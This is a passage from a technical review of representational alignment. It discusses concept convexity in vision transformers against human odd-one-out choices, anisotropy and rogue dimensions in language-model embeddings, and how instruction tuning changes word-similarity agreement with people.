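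The hidden-parts explanation fits BEiT best. Data2vec learns to give a partly hidden image the same representation as the complete image, so it has less need to return to raw detail, and its convexity was 3 to 6 points higher in the last layer than in the middle. The classifier explanation gets some support from *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, 2025), which compared four vision transformers and found that more supervision tends to reduce the semantic organisation of their representations. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled the concepts that individual neurons respond to. Early layers mostly encoded colours and textures, and later ones encoded objects and animals. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of concepts and shifted them towards the new task, so it may discard distinctions that people use but the labels don't require. That would explain a loss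 of agreement with people in data2vec, but not why fine-tuned ViT agrees with people better than pretrained ViT.

### What the correlations rest on

Dorszewski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between convexity and odd-one-out accuracy in the first half of the layers across all twelve networks. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for the pretrained networks and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. These figures pool many layers from each network, and neighbouring layers are far from independent. Two scores that both rise with depth will correlate strongly in pooled data, whether or not networks with more convex concepts match human choices better.

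Comparing different networks at the same depth removes this problem. The paper lists both scores for the first, middle and last layers, and the correlations across networks come to:

| Networks | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Six fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

With n networks, the usual test statistic for a correlation r is

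t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With n = 6, a correlation must exceed 0.81 (t > 2.78) to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the six does. But six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Depth alone can produce correlations like the pooled ones. Combining the first-layer and middle-layer scores of all twelve networks gives a correlation of 0.95, although the correlation within any single layer never exceeds 0.69. Combining the middle-layer and last-layer scores of the fine-tuned networks gives −0.63, although the correlation within each of those layers is positive. The pooled correlation of −0.54 may therefore reflect little more than the pattern already seen in the layer profiles, where convexity keeps rising after agreement with people has begun to fall. It is poor evidence that a fine-tuned network with more convex concepts agrees less with people.

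Dorszewski and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer. It was strongly negative in the late layers of the fine-tuned networks, except the last, where it was 0.07. Each correlation is based on only six networks, and these are not fully independent, because the base and large versions of a family share a design and a training method.

The correlations within single networks are more persuasive. Across the layers of pretrained BEiT, which was trained to predict hidden parts of images, convexity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 in the base model and 0.98 in the large one. For data2vec, which was pretrained in a similar way, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.95. Depth still contributes, since any two scores that rise with depth tend to correlate. But in BEiT both scores rise and then fall, so they must peak at about the same layer to correlate this closely. The correlations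 were much weaker in networks trained to classify images: 0.62 to 0.68 for the four ViT networks and, after fine-tuning, 0.70 and 0.46 for BEiT and 0.44 and 0.27 for data2vec.

### Fitting the networks to human answers

To test whether the link is causal, Dorszewski and colleagues raised odd-one-out accuracy and looked for a change in convexity. They fitted the naive transform, a matrix and a shift learned from the human triplet answers, to the first, middle and last layers of each network. They then applied it to images outside the triplets and measured convexity again. The table gives the last-layer results, in per cent, before and after the fit.

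| Network | Accuracy, pretrained | Convexity, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Convexity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 34.7 → 50.1 | 56.5 → 58.2 | 41.3 → 52.3 | 72.5 → 68.1 |
| ViT large | 34.5 → 48.3 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 44.6 → 51.6 | 68.3 → 66.0 |
| BEiT base | 37.0 → 50.1 | 20.5 → 25.5 | 38.4 → 53.1 | 64.8 → 65.6 |
| BEiT large | 37.0 → 49.4 | 20.2 → 24.2 | 36.3 → 52.1 | 71.7 → 63.6 |
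| data2vec base | 41.2 → 54.8 | 40.2 → 43.8 | 33.7 → 52.9 | 66.3 → 66.7 |
| data2vec large | 41.8 → 55.4 | 57.7 → 63.4 | 35.3 → 52.5 | 71.8 → 70.1 |
| Average change | +13.7 | +3.1 | +14.1 | −2.5 |

In the pretrained networks, accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average and convexity by 3.1, with ViT large the only one whose convexity fell. In the fine-tuned networks, accuracy rose about as much, but convexity fell in four of the six. (The paper's text gives an average gain of 13.0 points for the fine-tuned networks, but its table and the poster by Dorszewski and colleagues both give 14.1.)

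A t-test across the six pretrained networks gives p = 0.03 for the rise in convexity, but most of the rise comes from the BEiT and data2vec families. The average change is 4.5 points for BEiT, 4.7 for data2vec and 0.2 for ViT. Counting each family once gives p = 0.17.

The results at other depths are mixed. In the first layer, convexity rose in five of the six pretrained networks and five of the six fine-tuned ones, by about 1.6 points on average. In the middle layer of the pretrained networks, it rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one, for an average rise of 0.4 points. In the middle layer of the fine-tuned networks, it fell in all six, by 2.2 points on average. Dorszewski and colleagues call the gains in the first and middle layers of the pretrained networks significant and take them to indicate a causal relation. But their standard error of 0.1 covers only the uncertainty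 in each network's score, not the variation in the effect between networks, which in the middle layer is several times larger than the average effect.

The transformed networks show most clearly that networks can agree with people equally well whether their categories are compact or scattered. After the fit, pretrained ViT base and pretrained BEiT base both match 50.1 per cent of human choices, but their convexity is 58.2 and 25.5 per cent respectively. Across all twelve networks, accuracy after the fit ranges from 48 to 56 per cent, and convexity from 24 to 71 per cent.

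### What a rise in graph convexity can mean

Tětková and colleagues prove that applying an invertible matrix and a shift leaves Euclidean convexity unchanged. The 3.1-point change therefore can't mean that the categories became more convex under Gärdenfors's original definition.

Rescaling a representation can change its graph convexity by changing which points are neighbours. Suppose two animals are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), a chair is at (1, 2), and each point is connected to its nearest neighbour. The animals are 4 apart but only 2.24 from the chair, so the only path between them runs through the chair, and the graph convexity of "animal" is 0. Dividing the second coordinate by four moves the animals to (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the chair to (1, 0.5). The animals are now 1 apart and 1.12 from the chair, so they become direct neighbours and the score rises to 1. The straight line between the animals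 does not touch the chair in either case.

A matrix fitted to human answers should do roughly this to any direction that hardly affects people's choices, such as one for background colour, while giving more weight to directions that separate broad categories. The 27 categories also come from people and cover the same 1,854 objects, so some rise in convexity would be unsurprising even if the two properties had no deeper connection.

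The rise is small for such a drastic change. In CLIP, the naive transform gave most images a new nearest neighbour. If the same happened here, the new neighbours must have come from the same broad category about as often as the old ones did. Fine-tuning had already stretched many of the directions that separate categories. In the fine-tuned networks, the transform may shrink some of these again, such as those that separate two categories people find similar. The study does not test this conjecture.

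The intervention also can't isolate human agreement as the cause, because the matrix changes many properties of the point cloud at once. Fitting the same kind of matrix to scrambled answers would show how much convexity changes without any human information. The original matrix could also be compared with the gLocal transform, which preserves local neighbourhoods. If convexity rose equally under these two, the cause would more likely be the change in broad layout than the shrinking of fine detail.

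AligNet, which changes all the weights of a network, would allow a stronger test. In maps published by Google DeepMind (2025), an aligned classifier has clearly separate clusters for food, animals and furniture, while the original has no visible organisation. Graph convexity would probably be higher in the aligned network. But AligNet's training triplets encourage tight groups, so the test would need a control with equally tight groups but scrambled relations between them.

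### Raising convexity by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reliably raises convexity, so it provides a test in the opposite direction. The table gives the change, in percentage points, between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each network.

| Network | Convexity, middle layer | Accuracy, middle layer | Convexity, last layer | Accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | +0.6 | +0.2 | +16.0 | +6.6 |
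| ViT large | +0.5 | +0.1 | +9.6 | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | +8.2 | +2.2 | +44.3 | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | +7.6 | +2.9 | +51.5 | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | +13.8 | +4.1 | +26.1 | −7.4 |
| data2vec large | +0.1 | +0.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| Average | +5.1 | +1.6 | +26.9 | +0.6 |

In the last layer, average convexity rose by 26.9 points, almost nine times as much as under the naive transform, but average odd-one-out accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose in ViT, fell in data2vec and barely moved in BEiT. BEiT large had the largest gain in convexity (51.5 points) but lost slightly in accuracy, while ViT large had the smallest gain in convexity (9.6 points) and the largest in accuracy. Making categories more compact is not enough to make a network's similarity judgements more human-like.

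The middle layer shows a different pattern, which Dorszewski and colleagues do not discuss. Fine-tuning raised both convexity and human agreement in all six networks, and the networks that gained more of one also gained more of the other. The correlation between the two gains is 0.98, well above the 0.81 needed for significance with six networks. Some of this correlation is trivial, because the middle layer barely changed in three of the networks, so neither score could move much. In the other three, the scores could have moved in opposite directions, as they did in the last layer of data2vec, but both rose. This is consistent with the idea that training on labels helps the first half of a network build human-like categories and makes convexity and human agreement diverge only in later layers.

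Differences in training data make the contrast between families hard to interpret. According to the paper, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k (roughly 21,000 categories) and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. But its list of model files includes versions of BEiT fine-tuned on the larger set, and Tětková and colleagues describe the data2vec base model as pretrained on the smaller one. BEiT may therefore differ from the others because of the labels used in fine-tuning, and data2vec because of the images used in pretraining. ViT is also the only family pretrained with labels, so a comparison of three families cannot separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of ViT's other differences.

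Dorszewski and colleagues call for a large-scale study of these factors. Tětková's website, which has news up to April 2026, lists no such study among her selected publications. The most informative study would train a single architecture on the same images with several objectives, and save copies of each model during training so that researchers could see whether convexity or agreement changes first.

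### Convex structure inside DINOv2

Tětková and colleagues suggested that attention might help transformers form convex structures because it relies on a softmax. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later developed this idea into a detailed proposal about DINOv2.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors v₁, v₂, …, called values, with one value for every token in the image:

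y = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

The softmax guarantees that the weights α are positive and sum to 1. The result y must therefore lie in the convex hull of the values, the smallest convex set that contains them all. With three values, this is a triangle. Each head's output then goes through a linear map, which turns the triangle into another triangle, and the layer adds up the outputs of all the heads. The set of possible totals is the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls:

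P ⊕ Q = { p + q : p in P, q in Q }

The Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, for example, is a rectangle.

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 represents each token as a sum of a few mixtures, each combining landmark points, or archetypes, from a separate set. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a position among animals, a position among colours (near brown) and a position among textures (near fluffy). They present this as a version of Gärdenfors's theory, with archetypes as the prototypes. The match is loose because archetypes are the corners of a region, whereas a typical member, such as a robin among birds, would probably lie nearer the middle.

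The mathematics of attention alone does not establish the proposal. An attention head with random weights also produces weighted averages, so the convex hulls do not result from learning, and neither do the convex regions in a classifier's last layer. The head computes its values from the input image, so each image has its own hulls, and the argument does not guarantee a fixed corner for "rabbit". The argument also leaves out the feed-forward output and the token's previous vector, which a layer adds to the attention output.

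Fel and colleagues offer three observations from the last layer, which they describe as compatible with the proposal rather than proof of it. One is that a straight line between two tokens' vectors quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while the shortest path through a neighbour graph stays close to it. The graph path is almost bound to stay close because it consists of real tokens. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so straight lines between its points should stay inside it. The observation fits the proposal only because each token uses just a few of the available sets, and a union of different sums need not be convex. The finding is better evidence that the cloud of tokens is curved or patchy than that it has the proposed structure. It also illustrates why Euclidean and graph convexity can differ so much in these networks.

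Mixtures of about ten archetypes also reconstruct the tokens of an image more accurately than a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here 8 out of 32,000. This is striking because requiring every vector to be a weighted average of archetypes is a much stricter condition. But the archetypes have the advantage of being built from the tokens of the image in question, while the dictionary has to serve all images. Finally, archetypes tend to be active together in distinct groups, as one would expect if there were separate sets for properties such as colour and texture. Such groups could arise in other ways, and Fel and colleagues call the whole picture a working hypothesis in the version of the paper they published at a conference in 2026.

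Even if the hypothesis is right, it would not establish whether convex concepts are associated with human-like similarity. It involves no human judgements, and it concerns patches within an image, whereas Dorszewski and colleagues measured categories of whole images. A network could mix archetypes as proposed and still represent cars and apples as more similar than people judge them to be.

The sets would also be difficult to identify from one layer's vectors, because different sets can have the same sum. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and one down, but also the sum of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which contain information about the separate parts before the network adds them together.

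## Dominant directions in language models and word-similarity scores

In many language models, the vectors of two unrelated words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Such vectors are anisotropic, meaning they point mostly along a few directions instead of spreading evenly. They may share a large common component, or a few coordinates may vary far more than the rest, or both. Comparing raw cosines with human judgements may then test little besides those few directions.

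Suppose a model represents "tiger" as (30, 3, 1) and "teapot" as (30, −1, 3). Their dot product is 900 − 3 + 3 = 900 and each has a squared length of 910, so their cosine is 900/910, or 0.989. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (3, 1) and (−1, 3) and their cosine is 0, so the high score comes from the large coordinate they share and barely reflects the difference in the other two.

Uniformly high cosines don't necessarily spoil a comparison with people, because odd-one-out choices and rank correlations use only the order of the cosines. If "lion" is (30, 2, 2), its cosine with "tiger" is 0.999, which is still higher than the cosine between "teapot" and "tiger". But the order can change if the first coordinate depends on something other than meaning, such as a word's position in the sentence. If "lion" is at (10, 2, 2) instead, its cosine with "tiger" falls to 0.982, and "tiger"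 is closer to "teapot" than to "lion".

### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy, the uneven spread of vector directions, as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences. The average is 0 if directions are evenly spread. It was above 0 in every layer after the input, and generally rose with depth, in two transformers (BERT and GPT-2) and in ELMo, an older recurrent network. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and subtracted this average from other similarity measures. For example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word whose vectors in different sentences average 0.95 has vectors less alike than those of unrelated words, although 0.95 alone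 would suggest that they are nearly identical.

The average cosine mostly reflects where the cloud's centre lies. If u is a vector scaled to length 1 and ū is the mean of all such vectors, then over random pairs

average cosine = ‖ū‖²

An average of 0.81 therefore means that the mean vector has a length of 0.9. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that the measure approaches 1 when the cloud's centre is far from the origin and is 0 when the cloud is centred on the origin, no matter how elongated it is. Detecting elongation requires a measure that is unaffected by shifts, such as effective dimensionality.

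Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high cosines. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the tiger and the teapot, the first coordinate contributes 900/910 to the cosine, and the others contribute −3/910 and 3/910. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four transformers whose representations have 768 coordinates. They also removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones (r², where 1 is perfect). The table gives the results for the last layer.

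| Model | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08. The r² of 0.028 means that this coordinate also determined which pairs looked similar, because removing a constant coordinate would have left their order almost unchanged. In word2vec and GloVe, older models with one fixed vector per word, no coordinate contributed more than about 11 per cent.

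Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. Many of them responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, though the effect was larger in BERT. Removing the top five brought the average cosine below 0.25 in every layer of every model, so the cone was largely due to a few coordinates. After the removal, different occurrences of one word were more alike than random words in all of these layers.

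### Agreement with human ratings of words

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the rogue dimensions hide human-like structure, using four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness: RG65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Dropping rare words left 4,577 pairs. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, computed the cosine for each pair, and took Spearman's correlation between the cosines and the ratings. In the last layers, the cosines of the original vectors correlated poorly with the ratings. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as a sign that these layers specialise in the training task and lose word meaning.

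Standardising replaces each coordinate x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a large sample of text. This raised the correlation with human ratings in nearly every layer, the exceptions being BERT's early layers. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better. Timkey and van Schijndel plot the correlations as curves without listing values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

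Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance. The example with (10, 2, 2) for "lion" shows why. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10 over the whole vocabulary, and the other two have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2.

| Treatment | Tiger and teapot | Tiger and lion |
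|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| Subtract the means | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Standardise | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Rank the coordinates within each vector | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Delete the first coordinate | 0 | 0.89 |

Centring moves the cloud to the origin, but the lion still differs from the others by 20 in the first coordinate, so it ends up on the opposite side of the origin from them. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks that gap to 2. Ranking replaces the values in each vector with their ranks before correlating them, so a value of 30 counts only as the largest. In the real models, ranking improved agreement with human similarity judgements in every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

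A fourth method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and deletes the principal directions with the most variance, in this case seven. It generally worked, but left poor correlations in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, deleting only one direction worked better, so the result depends on how many directions the researcher chooses to delete.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, avoid that choice by whitening the vectors:

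z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions that run across several coordinates, which standardising can miss. It improved results on standard benchmarks of semantic similarity, particularly for highly anisotropic models. This is the pattern to expect if dominant directions caused the poor agreement. However, none of the models in either study is recent.

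### Attention or training

Researchers initially attributed anisotropy to word frequency. Training a model to predict tokens keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction, and the other vectors drift too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that word frequency can't be the whole cause. They found high average cosine similarities in language models that take characters or bytes as input, and so have no rare vocabulary items, and in speech transformers, where every layer averaged at least 0.2. Most convolutional vision networks, by contrast, were close to isotropic.

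Godey and colleagues propose an alternative based on attention. Each attention head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every token, and how much one token attends to another depends on the dot product of its query with the other's key. When they added a common vector to all the inputs of an untrained layer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. In a retrained copy of BERT, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line during training while attention became more concentrated.

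A little algebra shows how a shared component could sharpen attention. Write each query as the average q̄ plus a deviation δq, and each key likewise:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term raises the scores of the same keys for every query, and it grows with the length of q̄. A large component common to the queries can therefore concentrate attention on a few tokens, which a component common to the keys alone cannot do.

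Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer argued the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). They found that the larger models in the Pythia family, a set of openly released language models, have isotropic embedding spaces, and attributed this to the final normalisation step, which training had adjusted. If ordinary transformers can end up isotropic, attention does not make anisotropy inevitable. Godey and colleagues also report two exceptions, the vision transformers ViT and MiT, which had low average cosines in every layer.

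Attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either. ELMo is anisotropic but has no transformer layers, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information along the text without attention. The evidence of Godey and colleagues therefore supports the claim that attention tends to produce anisotropy, though other parts of a network can also produce it and training can counteract this tendency.

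In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) compared saved copies of models from different stages of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average. The correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which were trained on a more balanced mix of languages with a different objective. Bernas and colleagues also found that training updates were unusually strong along directions they had estimated from the activations, which suggests that training amplifies them. A decisive test of the role of word frequency would be to retrain the same architecture on text with altered word frequencies.

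### Whether anisotropy does harm

Anisotropy harms naive similarity measurements. Ono and colleagues applied ten standard cosine-based tests of social bias to seven models. After whitening, more than 30 per cent of the results gained or lost statistical significance.

It is less clear that anisotropy harms the models themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel cite earlier work in which penalizing high cosines during training improved machine translation. But *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy conflicts with tight clusters and linear classification. If so, a network with compact concept regions, like those in the convexity studies, might need some anisotropy. However, the argument concerns ideal solutions, which a trained network may never reach.

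Some dominant coordinates are also useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern language models to a simple strategy of favouring frequent words unless the other coordinates outweigh that preference. This is in tension with the finding that GPT-2 and XLNet hardly needed their dominant coordinates, but the models and the criteria for picking out a coordinate differ. A coordinate that raises the probability of "the" can help a model predict text and still be a nuisance when its representations are used to judge how similar a tiger is to a lion.

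### Very large activations in current models

Cosines remain high in more recent models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers where multilingual models share the most between languages.

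Much recent work studies massive activations, single values that are 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as typical values in their layer. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they can stay nearly constant whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they arise at one layer and that the residual stream then carries them to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that whether a token develops massive activations depends on one coordinate of the input to a particular feed-forward block, and that the position of this coordinate is fixed for each model.

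Massive activations usually appear on the first token of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that they force the token vectors of that text to have one dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how far the others lie along the first one's line. The dominant direction then accounts for a share of the total squared length of at least

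(M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first vector has a length of 1,000 and 99 others have lengths of 10, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so the share is at least 99 per cent even when α is 0. An intervention in Llama 3 8B confirmed the cause. The first token's vector is normally about a hundred times as long as the others, but removing the feed-forward output for that token at the first layer kept its vector within twice their length, and the dominance disappeared.

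This kind of dominance comes from one token, so its effect on similarity scores depends on how researchers reduce a text to a single vector. Averaging all the token vectors in a sentence can hide differences in meaning. For example, if the first token has the same vector of length 1,000 in every sentence and the nine other tokens have vectors of length 10, any two sentence averages have a cosine of at least 0.98. Leaving out the first token avoids this. Studies that feed in single words with nothing before them have a similar problem, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that tokens in first position had average cosines above 0.99 with one another in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

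Removing massive activations from the model itself may be unwise. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the rise of these activations during pretraining closely tracks the model's accuracy on deliberately perturbed input vectors. Researchers who only want to compare similarities can correct a copy of the vectors they are comparing, without changing the model.

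### Comparing raw cosines with human judgements

Some common corrections, such as subtracting the average cosine of random pairs, as Ethayarajh did, don't address the problem. Subtracting this average makes different layers and models easier to compare, but it lowers every cosine in a layer by the same amount, so it changes neither the layer's odd-one-out choices nor its correlation with human ratings.

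Using Spearman's correlation in RSA is also different from ranking the coordinates, because it ranks word pairs by their similarity. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares people's odd-one-out choices among words with cosine distances from language models, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.37 for BERT large. Ranking the pairs removes the effect of a uniform rise in cosines, but if a rogue dimension has already put the teapot ahead of the lion, the teapot will still rank higher.

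Centring changes the order and makes a difference in current models. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, studied 5,000 nouns in eight instruction-tuned models. They predicted the cosines between a model's word vectors from its own choices of related words, from older word vectors and from the other models' cosines. On average, these predictors explained 50.3 per cent of the variance with raw vectors and 58.7 per cent with centred ones. Centred cosines were therefore more predictable, but the study used no human ratings, so it doesn't show that they are more human-like.

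Standardising has the best support from human ratings, and whitening is a stronger version of the same idea. Both can bring out information in directions with little variance. In multilingual models, for example, *A Systematic Comparison* found that the main directions held 98 per cent of the variance, but that the other directions still encoded a token's language. But whitening also enlarges directions that contain only noise.

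Whitening needs many more samples than the vectors have coordinates. With fewer samples than coordinates, it can make every pair of vectors equally similar. Ono and colleagues estimated their covariance matrices from 100,000 text samples for vectors with at most 768 coordinates.

These corrections reweight the space much as a transform fitted to human answers does, but their weights come from the model's own variance, so they cannot build human judgements into the score. A fitted transform can also shrink a rogue dimension, and some of the gain from fitting may come from that alone. Comparing the fitted score with both the raw and the standardised scores would separate this effect from the contribution of the human answers.

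*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks for anisotropy with two quick measures, the average cosine of random pairs of vectors and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. When all vectors are equally long, the first is the square of the second. Both measures detect a cloud of vectors that lies far from the origin, but they miss a centred cloud that varies far more along one axis than along the others. Recomputing the human agreement score without the few coordinates that vary most would also detect that case.

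## Word-similarity judgements before and after instruction tuning

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers requests instead. Few of these examples involve comparing words, such as judging whether a telescope is more like binoculars or a university. But the training changes the weights that produce the words' vectors, so it can change which words lie close together. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) measured how well these vectors match human judgements in 32 openly available models with 270 million to 9 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were only pretrained and 15 were instruction-tuned.

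The human answers come from the three-terms task, a data set that Borghesani and colleagues published in 2023. The 1,322 participants saw triplets made up of an anchor word and two other words, and chose which of the two was closer in meaning to the anchor. At least 17 people judged each triplet. Excluding ties leaves 2,539 triplets with a majority answer. A model's choice is whichever of the two words has a vector with the higher cosine with the anchor's. Choice accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the majority answer, and guessing would score 0.50.

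Linhardt and colleagues took the last token's vector at every layer and subtracted that layer's mean vector over all words. This centring raised accuracy slightly in most cases, as expected if the raw vectors are anisotropic. The table gives the accuracy of each model's best layer, and the accuracy of the tuned models when asked the question in words.

| Model | Vectors, pretrained | Vectors, instruction-tuned | Prompted answers |
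|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM 450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | none valid |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
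| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

### Level with a typical participant

The average participant agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, and the vectors of a pretrained model with only 450 million parameters matched that rate. Model size had no consistent effect on the vectors' accuracy. Even the smallest model scored higher than the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which scored 0.74. These norms are a large set of ratings of how strongly people experience what a word names through each sense and part of the body.

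Models here are scored against the majority answer, so a perfect score of 1.00 is possible. In THINGS, they have to match individual answers, so the noise ceiling limits their score. The best models match the majority about as often as a typical participant does (0.82), but still miss it on nearly one triplet in five.

Some of these misses differ from a participant's lapses. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but all 17 pretrained models chose "rat". Most people also matched "dryer" with "lint" rather than "dishwasher", and "surfboard" with "pier" rather than "toothbrush", while every pretrained model did the opposite. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association, while the models' choices more often reflect type. They had picked out a few triplets on which people agreed strongly, so the examples don't show how common this difference is.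 "Rat" is also a defensible answer, since the task doesn't specify what kind of closeness counts.

The distances also say little about how much people disagree. To test this, Linhardt and colleagues scored human agreement on each triplet as the difference between the votes for the two words, divided by the total. A 17–0 split gives 1 and a 9–8 split gives 0.06. For the model, they used

1 − d₁/d₂

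where d₁ is the anchor's cosine distance to the nearer word and d₂ its distance to the farther one. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75, a clear preference, while 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.125. The correlation between the two scores stayed below 0.4 in every model, whatever its size. Layers with higher choice accuracy tracked disagreement better (r = 0.93 for pretrained and 0.95 for tuned models), but even the best layers did so only weakly.

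Accuracy changed with depth differently across model families. In OpenELM 1.1B it rose almost steadily until the last third of the network. In pretrained Gemma 2 2B it had two peaks, which instruction tuning largely flattened. Accuracy generally kept rising until the later layers, unlike in the vision transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, where agreement with people peaked around the middle layers. Accuracy changed most smoothly with depth in the residual stream and varied most from layer to layer in the attention outputs.

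### Where the gain from tuning comes from

Instruction tuning raised choice accuracy by 0.11 to 0.14 in the four Qwen-2.5 models and by 0.19 in Minitron-4B. In the nine other models with both pretrained and tuned versions, the average gain was only 0.01, about the size of the sampling error in a single score. All the tuned models scored between 0.77 and 0.82, as most of the other pretrained models already had. The large gains therefore only brought models that had scored lower before tuning up to the same range as the rest.

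The weak results before tuning may be partly due to how the words were presented. The pretrained models received each word alone, after a beginning-of-text marker if the model requires one, while the tuned models received it inside a chat template, after other tokens. Qwen models don't use a beginning-of-text marker, so a one-token word sits in the first position, where massive activations usually appear, while the last token of a longer word sits later. The vectors could then split into two groups, one for one-token words and one for longer words, and subtracting a single mean would not merge them.

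This explanation is a conjecture. It is consistent with the finding that some layers of the pretrained models, mainly in the residual stream of Qwen and Minitron, tracked human disagreement even less well than their choice accuracy would predict. The residual stream carries massive activations. Putting the same neutral text before each word in both versions of a model would show how much of the gain comes from training.

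### Asking the model instead

A tuned model can also answer similarity questions directly. Linhardt and colleagues asked models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, in random order, and averaged the results over three runs. Accuracy rose with model size, from 0.44 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.79 in the largest, although the vectors of these models scored almost the same as one another. The OpenELM models gave no valid answers, but their vectors were among the highest-scoring.

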